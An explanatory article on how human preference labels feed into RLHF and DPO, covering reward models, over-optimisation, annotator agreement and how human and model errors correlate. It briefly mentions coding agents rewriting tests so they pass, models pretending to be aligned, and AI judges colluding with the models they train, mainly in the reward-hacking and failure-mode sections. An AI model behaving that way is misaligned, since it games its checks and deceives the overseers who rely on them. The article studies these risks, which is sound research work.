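# Human labelling as a safety mechanism in language model training

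## How human judgements enter language model training

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first train the model to predict text, then adjust it using feedback on its answers. Much of that feedback consists of labels, which are recorded judgements about a model's output, for example that the first of two answers is better or that an answer is harmful. The people who produce labels are called annotators, and they may be crowd workers, contractors, or sometimes doctors or programmers. Whether annotators make the finished model safer depends a good deal on how their labels are processed afterwards, which is mostly done with statistics.

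### From raw text to an assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training stages for InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built on its earlier GPT-3. InstructGPT became the foundation of ChatGPT.

Pretraining comes first and involves no annotators. Developers train the model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet, adjusting its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but continuing a web page is not the same as doing what a user wants. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 continued with an invented question-and-answer session about socks and enlightenment.

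In the next stage, annotators write demonstrations, which are the answers they would want to see, and developers fine-tune the model by continuing the same next-token training on them. InstructGPT's demonstrations covered 12,725 training prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends), and annotators also wrote almost nine in ten of those prompts.

In the next stage, annotators judge answers instead of writing them. OpenAI's annotators saw between four and nine answers to one prompt. They rated each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or contained violent content, and ranked the whole set, with ties allowed. A ranking can be split into preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Four ranked answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so the 33,207 training prompts at this stage produced far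 more pairs than prompts.

Nobody can pay people to judge every answer that a model produces over a whole training run. Developers therefore fit a reward model to the pairs. This is a second language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number for an answer, the reward. The link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. It makes the probability that answer A beats answer B the logistic function of the difference in reward:

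$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A has a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 1.0, the difference is 1 and the probability that an annotator picks A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5. Chess ratings use the same idea, with the gap in Elo points giving the chance that one player beats the other. Fitting adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice, which here is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Picking B also changes the rewards much more, pulling them towards each other.

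This formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 0.73. A reward therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparisons alone don't determine how high it must be for an answer to be acceptable. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero.

The last stage treats the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the proximal policy optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT went through this stage on 31,144 prompts with no new human labels. Fitting a reward model to human labels and then training the policy to score well on it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later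 method, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

Developers do not maximise the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the demonstration stage:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, y an answer sampled from the policy π, π_ref the frozen starting model, and β the weight of the penalty for moving away from that model. On average the second term is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, so an answer a thousand times as probable under the policy as under the starting model loses 0.02 × ln 1000, about 0.14, from its reward.

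Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores for very different answers are unreliable. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, printed samples from a policy trained without the penalty. An automatic classifier rewarded that policy for cheerful text, and it produced strings like "instantly easily easily easily" instead of sentences. This is over-optimisation, in which training against an imperfect score raises the score while true quality falls. The penalty limits the problem but does not remove it. In the same experiments, a policy with more room to drift still earned more reward, but its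 text was less natural.

### Origins in games and simulated robots

The method began outside language, with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise success but cannot easily demonstrate it or write it down as a formula. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per judgement. With about 700 comparisons, simulated robots performed nearly as well as they did with ordinary training on the true score. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with more mixed results. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. People judged under 1% of what the system did, and a reward model trained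 on their judgements scored the rest.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined comparisons with human demonstrations of the games. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models a year later. Five thousand comparisons were enough to set the style of a continuation. For summaries they used up to 60,000, and the policy mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Annotators liked these summaries, perhaps because copying is quick to check. Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with 64,832 comparisons and supervised the annotators much more closely, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback.

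InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to nearly any request a customer might type. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after testing how well they spotted sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers. They agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second, unscreened group, which supplied no training data, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Most comparisons had only one annotator because of cost. Even so, annotators preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

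### Online and offline training

A policy changes as it trains, so labels on its early answers may be a poor guide to its later ones. Offline training has this limitation because it uses a fixed set of labels collected beforehand. Online training instead collects labels on the current policy's answers throughout training.

Christiano and colleagues tested gathering all the labels at the start instead of throughout training. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the same volley went on indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and there were no new labels to teach it the rest. Human error was not a factor, because these runs used simulated annotators that always chose by the true score. Results for language were mixed. Ziegler and colleagues found no real difference for the style tasks, but for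 summaries of Reddit posts, annotators preferred the online version, trained with labels gathered throughout, 64% of the time according to the paper's results table, or 71% according to its introduction. The margin was similar for news summaries.

Online labelling has its own disadvantages. Ziegler and colleagues had to run labelling, reward fitting and policy training together, so a bug in any one of them broke the whole system. By the time they identified a careless annotator, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model. They recommended working in batches instead, where one collects labels, freezes the reward model, trains the policy, and then collects labels on the new policy's answers. Stiennon and colleagues did roughly this and called it "offline", although it falls between the two definitions above. InstructGPT was closer to fully offline, since most of its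 comparisons were between answers from models that had only been through the demonstration stage.

### Where people enter

Comparisons get most of the attention, but people can shape a model at several other points.

| Point of entry | What a person does there | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Writes a good answer to a prompt | The model from which the policy starts |
| Comparisons | Picks the better answer or ranks several | The reward model |
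| Written rules | States what counts as a better answer | Every label made under those rules |
| Grading criteria | Chooses the scale, the yes-or-no questions or the pass mark | What a label or score can express |
| Test sets | Selects prompts kept out of training and judges the answers | What the developer knows about the result |
| Release decisions | Weighs the test results and approves or holds back the model | Whether users get the model at all |

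The few people who write labelling instructions can influence a model more than the many who apply them. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for InstructGPT's annotators and settled doubtful cases in a chat room, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the researchers' preferences as well as the annotators'. Annotators had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but had to do the reverse in the final evaluations. The same annotator could therefore have had to rank the same two answers in opposite orders at different times. The researchers also suspected that their instruction to reward humility about uncertain facts had helped make the model hedge on simple questions.

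The interface annotators use also matters, according to Shi (2026) in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*. One newer interface breaks two long answers into separate factual claims and links the corresponding ones, so annotators do not have to keep both texts in mind. Shi also lists richer kinds of feedback than a choice between answers, such as corrections and descriptions. The argument rests on a framework and two case studies of interfaces that Shi helped design, so it is better evidence that these design choices exist than of how much they change a trained model.

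An LLM judge can take over some of these jobs. It is a language model that receives a prompt, one or more answers and usually some written criteria, and returns a score or a preference. Developers can steer it with plain-language instructions, without first fitting it to thousands of pairs as they would a reward model. They use LLM judges to run tests, and they can also use the verdicts in training in place of human labels, which is called AI feedback. A person still has to choose the judge and write its criteria.

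### Measuring agreement

Anyone who relies on labels, from people or from an LLM judge, needs to know how far two sources of labels agree. The plain percentage misleads, because two annotators who click at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of cases on which the two agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

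Suppose two annotators each check 100 answers for harm and each mark 20 as harmful. They agree on 14 harmful answers and 74 harmless ones, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.88. By chance they would both say "harmful" 0.2 × 0.2 of the time and both say "harmless" 0.8 × 0.8 of the time, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.68. Kappa is then 0.20/0.32, or about 0.63. If each annotator instead marks only 5 answers as harmful, and never the same ones, they still agree on 90 answers out of 100, but chance predicts 90.5, so kappa is slightly below zero. Safety labels usually have this problem because most answers are harmless, so a high percentage of agreement can hide that two annotators have no shared idea of which answers are harmful.

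Kappa also makes different labelling tasks roughly comparable. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.45 if they had chosen between two equally popular options. The figure is approximate because they could also declare ties. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four answers, where chance agreement is 25%. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, which gives a similar kappa, near 0.47. Agreement rates that involved their hired annotators were between 38% and 46%, or 0.17 to 0.28 in kappa. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their annotators more closely in response to that gap, and these annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed among themselves.

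### Labelling an answer and approving an action

When an annotator marks an answer as harmful, the label slightly changes the reward model, and through it the policy's later behaviour on similar prompts. The label does not block the answer, which was a sample that no user was waiting for. By contrast, a person who must confirm a payment before an AI system sends it decides whether that payment goes ahead, but the model's parameters stay the same unless somebody stores the decision and trains on it later. Claims that human labelling makes models safer refer to the annotator's kind of influence. Oversight, the ability to see what a model does, understand it, and stop or change it, is a separate power. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators supplied tens of thousands of labels but could not halt a training run.

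## The argument that human labelling makes models safer

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the simplest version of the argument: if human raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training will shift probability towards harmless answers. That explains how labels could make a model safer, but it doesn't explain why the labels have to come from people. A complete argument needs five premises:

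1. Nobody can write wanted behaviour down completely as a formula, so someone has to judge individual cases.
2. Annotators give real judgements and recognise bad outputs when they see them.
3. Training passes those judgements on to the model faithfully.
4. People make different errors from models, so they catch bad outputs that automation misses.
5. Human judgement arrives in time to change the outcome.

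If all five premises hold, a developer who removes people from labelling removes a safeguard. Premise 2 needs its own evidence, since annotators sometimes mark a flawed answer as the better one. Premise 5 needs separate evidence about who can hold back or withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### Harm that no rule covers

The hardest cases for premise 1 are harmful answers that every written rule allows. In a constructed example, a developer's rules require answers to be accurate, polite and lawful, and they forbid dangerous instructions and private information about other people. A retired man tells the model that his fiancée, whom he knows only online, needs money for an operation, and that his bank keeps questioning the transfer. He asks for a short letter telling the bank that the payment is a voluntary gift. The model writes a clear, courteous letter.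 Everything in it is true as far as he knows, and gifts are legal. But the letter also helps him get past the last safeguard between his savings and a probable fraudster. The same letter would be harmless from a man sending money to his daughter, so checking the letter alone can't distinguish the two cases. An annotator who had read the conversation and knew about romance scams would probably mark the answer as harmful.

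The developer could respond by adding a rule to warn any user who wants to send money to someone they have never met. That would cover the retired man, but it would also cover people paying a deposit to a landlord abroad or giving to a stranger's medical fundraiser. If the developer writes exceptions for these cases, a fraudster who poses as a landlord fits one of them. A broader rule, such as "do not help users into serious financial harm", has no gap of this kind, but somebody has to judge each conversation to apply it.

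That somebody could be an LLM judge applying a written principle, so Premise 1 supports having a judge but doesn't settle whether the judge should be a person. Annotators also work from written instructions, and one who applied the original rules literally would have passed the letter. People have another job, though, which is to notice problems with the rules and change them. Because the letter passed every check, the developer's records would show a success until someone noticed the problem. Whoever noticed it and changed the rule might do more good than many annotators applying the old one.

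The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards*, a guide to human review of automated decisions, argues that human reviewers bring domain expertise, ethical considerations and context that machines "may lack". An LLM judge given the whole conversation has the same text as the annotator, so any human advantage must come from what the annotator knows or cares about. Unlike annotators, the reviewers described in the guide act before a decision takes effect.

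Goals that look like formulas have the same problem. It is easy to check automatically whether a program passes its tests, but a coding agent may rewrite the tests so that they always pass. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit their training signals, describes this example and attributes such failures to a gap between complex human goals and the simplified scores that developers train on. A reward model fitted to human labels also produces a simplified score, which is a difficulty for premise 3.

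### What training does to a correct label

Even if annotators mark every letter like the retired man's as harmful, the reward model still has to estimate scores for answers no annotator saw. Over-optimisation can follow when training favours answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. The experiment needed a very large number of labels, so the researchers replaced human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one with the higher gold score. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.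 They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and recorded how the gold score changed.

They did this with reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF, and with best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's parameters, but it changes which answers come out, so it also has a KL divergence from the starting model. That divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers.

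With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score, R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The fitted numbers α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how quickly real quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly that improvement slows and then reverses with further optimisation. For best-of-n with made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and returns to zero at d = 5. Halving β to 0.1 moves the peak to d = 5 and doubles its height. The reinforcement learning curve also rises and then falls, but more gradually. Its gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice for best-of-n.

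The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of a new experiment up to n = 60,000. The proxy's score kept rising after the gold score had started to fall, so a developer who could see only the proxy would have thought training was still going well.

Random error in the proxy explains part of this. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both vary by the same amount, an answer scoring 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average, because the other point is luck. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so this kind of noise can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers moving away from those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped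 helping.

This experiment matters for premise 3 because its labels contained no mistakes. The gold model defined what was good and labelled every pair accordingly. Enough optimisation still lowered the gold score, so better annotators wouldn't have prevented the drop. Gao and colleagues also point out that real labels can differ from what people want, a second source of over-optimisation that their setup leaves out.

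Larger proxies reduced the problem, as their smaller β showed. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many labels improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same labels four times made no difference. The KL penalty helped no more than stopping the training early, since the gold score at a given distance was the same with or without it, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

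### Whether over-optimisation persists

These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how much real improvement a given number of labels can support. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

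$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. With few labels, moving the policy further from its starting point brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation.

The best gold scores in their experiments followed the square root of log M closely, even when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, but under either form extra labels help slowly. A five-hundredfold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of log M by only 40%, and doubling them again adds less than 3%. A developer who buys twice as many labels can therefore safely optimise only slightly more against them. Aouad and colleagues did not use human preferences, and they selected or reweighted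 sampled answers instead of training a policy, so their results apply to RLHF only indirectly.

New labels on the latest policy's answers may help more than extra labels on old answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, with new labels of this kind in each round. Strong optimisation pushed the gold score below zero after one round, but the score stayed positive after four. The best results came from keeping all the labels from earlier rounds and restarting the policy from the demonstration stage each round. Policies that continued from the previous round sometimes failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even with new labels. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy, and a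 larger model simulated the annotators.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists over-optimisation in RLHF, in best-of-n sampling and in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. The survey calls the eventual decline in quality a "structural guarantee" when developers optimise simplified objectives. That claim is too strong. The noise example shows that an imperfect score can mislead without ever making quality fall, and a developer can also stop optimising before quality peaks. The evidence supports a weaker version of premise 3, that training passes on human judgements fairly well for answers similar to those annotators labelled, but less reliably as the policy moves away from them.

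### How often people and models make the same mistake

Premise 4 can hold even if people are less accurate than machines. Suppose an automatic filter misses 10% of bad outputs and human reviewers miss 20%. Out of 1,000 bad outputs, the filter alone lets 100 through. If the reviewers' errors are independent of the filter's, they miss only 20% of those 100, so 20 get through. But if the reviewers miss everything the filter misses, all 100 still get through.

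Real cases usually lie between these extremes. If the miss rates are a and b, and φ is the correlation between the two sets of errors, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + \varphi\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

With 20% and 10%, the square root is 0.12, so each 0.1 of correlation adds 1.2 percentage points to the 2%.

The best direct measurement of φ for people and models comes from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, which included spotting deception, checking facts and recognising unsafe plans by AI agents. Majority answers from groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. On 12.7% of all items, the human groups were right and Sonnet was wrong. Both were wrong on 22.0%, compared with the 13.0% expected if their errors were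 independent. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

Putting those figures into the filter example shows how much correlation matters. In each row below, the first filter misses 10% of bad outputs and the second check misses 20%.

| How the errors relate | Bad outputs that both miss | Share of the filter's misses that the second check catches |
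|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 80% |
| Correlation of 0.41, as between people and a model | 6.9% | 31% |
| Correlation of 0.60, as between two models | 9.2% | 8% |
| Shared as far as possible | 10% | 0% |

So people would be a much better second check than another model with the same miss rate, although far worse than if their errors were independent of the first model's. The example borrows correlations from a different task, so the exact percentages mean little. Shi and colleagues also chose datasets on which their screening models scored below 70%, so people may have had more errors to correct than in an ordinary set of outputs. Most of their raters were not specialists, and specialists might have done better.

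Other recent studies also find that models share many of their errors. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to identify synthetic images in legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images. Correlations were 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among the errors of ten LLM judges. At that correlation, the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.21)).

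Using a different kind of automatic judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with models built specifically for grading, and found that the LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of these graders. The study could not tell whether the cause was similar training data, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters. Two LLM judges in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test using riddles from many cultures, shared about two-thirds of their errors. Both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

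### Combining human and model judgements

Human raters can make up for an AI's mistakes only if developers know when to rely on them. In Shi and colleagues' study, an ideal rule that picked the right answer whenever either the raters or Sonnet had it would have reached 78.0%. The actual rules, which mostly compared how confident the two sides were, did much worse. Across 260 configurations, the best rule for each one averaged 0.3 percentage points below using the more accurate source alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success in fact-checking, where using the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with human ones beat either alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) is also hopeful about combining the two, but notes that AI often outperforms plain human oversight.

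Raters are useful because their judgments differ from the model's, and showing them the model's work can also remove that difference. When Shi and colleagues' raters worked alone, they were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. This fell to 20.6% when they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet with short explanations. They did better on the items that Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, and a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the loss. The researchers treat the comparison as observational, so it does not prove that the assistance caused the loss, but Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its labels, explanations and confidence, and less so when they saw only search results and evidence. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on the labelling interface,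 because raters who form their own view first are more likely to catch a model's mistakes than raters who start from its answer.

### Whether training methods fail together

Similar arithmetic applies to whole training methods. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power use several layers of protection so that if one fails, another may still work. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, all ten still fail 10% of the time.

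To see which situation AI safety is in, they took seven techniques for making models safe and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. They then worked through the combinations using published research and their own reasoning. For human feedback (RLHF) and AI feedback based on written principles, they reached these answers:

| Condition | Could human feedback fail? | Could AI feedback fail? |
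|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the extra cost of safety | No | No |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes |
| Models learn early in development to pretend to be aligned | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems collude with one another | No | Yes |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes |
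| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes |

Human feedback has five of the seven weaknesses. AI feedback has the same five plus collusion, because the model being trained and the model judging it could work together. On this account, replacing people adds a weakness and removes none, which gives the original argument some support. But keeping people avoids only collusion, so human labels are a weak backup for AI feedback if the main worry is something else, such as a model that pretends to be aligned.

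Dung and Mai found less overlap between other techniques. They thought debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, was one of the few that could withstand early deception. Debate also keeps a person involved, but in a different role from ordinary labelling. They suggested combining it with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, because the two have mostly different weaknesses. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that debate works in training a leading general-purpose model.

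They describe the analysis as exploratory and their lists as incomplete. They measured no failure rates, and some entries rest on analogy. For example, they did not know whether the models in the insecure-code experiments had been trained with AI feedback. They assumed that AI feedback would offer no more protection than human feedback because the training is so similar. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, where people might catch a failure that training had missed.

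Human and AI feedback can share a weakness without failing at the same time. Human feedback breaks down when a model's answers become too difficult for people to judge. AI feedback may break down when a new model is much more capable than the model judging it, which could happen earlier or later. Until both have broken down, labels from one source could still expose mistakes in the other if someone compares them.

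## What direct preference optimisation removes and what it keeps

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes less engineering work and computing time than RLHF, but it doesn't reduce the need for human labelling. Every pair of answers in the training data still needs a label showing which is better, and nothing in the method lowers the number of pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* and tested it mostly on data that people had already labelled. This data included the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues and 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, each ending in two answers and a human choice between them.

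| Part of training | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled preference pairs | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | Yes | Yes |
| Separate reward model | Yes | No |
| New answers sampled from the policy during training | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | Yes | No |

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the objective that RLHF already uses, which is to maximise the reward minus β times the drift from the starting model π_ref. For any reward function r, this problem has an exact solution:

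$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With β = 0.1, an answer whose reward is 0.3 higher than another's gets a factor about 20 times as large, because e³ is about 20. The normalising term Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers to the prompt. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

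Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are already about 10⁴⁷ possible answers of ten tokens. RLHF avoids the sum by using reinforcement learning to move the policy gradually towards the solution. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged the formula to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

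The reward still contains Z(x), but Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. The difference then contains only probabilities that a developer can compute.

DPO puts the policy that is being trained, π_θ, in the place of the optimal policy π*, and adjusts it until the resulting reward differences fit the labels. Let ρ(y) be the probability that π_θ gives to an answer y, divided by the probability that π_ref gives to it. If y_w is the answer the annotator chose and y_l the one they rejected, the loss for the pair is

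$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. This is the loss for fitting a reward model, except that β times the log-ratio, log ρ(y), replaces the reward model's score. That quantity is the policy's implicit reward.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as under the starting model. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −1, which makes it about 0.37 times as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The probability of the annotator's choice is then about 0.574, and the loss is about 0.554. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the loss with log-ratios of +2 and −1 would be 0.854.

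Each training step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The push is proportional to the probability the policy currently gives to the wrong order, which is 0.426 in the example and 0.574 if the label is reversed. Pairs the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

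They also proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. That term changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so DPO and RLHF have the same solution in theory. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time.

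### How DPO made AI labels easier to use

A DPO run needs only a fixed file of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The training code is the same whether a person or a model decided which was better. A small team that could not afford annotators or easily run reinforcement learning could download a file of AI labels and start training.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, did this with Zephyr-7B (*Zephyr*, 2023). They started from the open model Mistral 7B and first trained it on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. They took their preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by various models. GPT-4 had rated every answer for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, the team used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked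 the rejected one at random from the other three. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, and no human annotators took part.

Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, compared with 6.86 for Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times larger and trained with RLHF. On AlpacaEval, a test of single answers, Zephyr's win rate was slightly lower, at 90.6% against 92.7%. GPT-4 graded both tests and had also rated the training answers, so Zephyr may have gained partly by learning what GPT-4 rates highly. The results also provide no evidence about safety. Tunstall and colleagues state that they aimed at helpfulness and did not consider whether the model produced harmful outputs or illegal advice.

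Zephyr's training still depended indirectly on human judgement, since OpenAI had used RLHF on GPT-4. But the team did not have to collect any human labels of its own, because it had GPT-4's ratings. DPO only made those ratings convenient to use. *UltraFeedback* (2023) used the same ratings to train ordinary reward models, which it then used for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore choose human or AI labels whether or not it uses DPO.

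*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a selected tenth of the pairs in UltraFeedback. Their win rates on a later version of AlpacaEval were 3 to 8 percentage points higher than those of models trained on the full set. The method selects pairs in which the preferred answer wins by a clear margin. This saves computation but not labelling, because a person or a model must label the pairs before the method can select from them.

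### Testing a reward inside the policy

A reward model is a separate program that a developer can examine before any policy trains on it. For instance, the developer could have it score a thousand pairs of harmful and harmless answers. If it gives higher scores to harmful answers that sound confident, the developer can fix the labels or the reward model before a policy learns the same mistake. The developer can later use the same reward model to score new answers, filter data or compare policies.

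*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) treats the reward model as an independent component that needs its own validation, and identifies its removal as the critical difference between RLHF and DPO. Removing it leaves developers with one less component to validate, but also takes away a stage at which testers could catch a problem.

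A tester can check the implicit reward instead. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) points out that it is available as soon as DPO training ends. Computing it takes only the probabilities that the trained policy and the starting model give to an answer. The tester can run the same thousand pairs and see which answer in each has the higher implicit reward. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) used implicit rewards to decide which new pairs to label. A developer who wants a separate reward model can still train one on the file of labelled pairs.

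DPO's implicit reward can still be tested, but it often ranks answers less accurately than an explicit reward model trained on the same labels. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often each kind ranked a new pair of answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

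| Test answers | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

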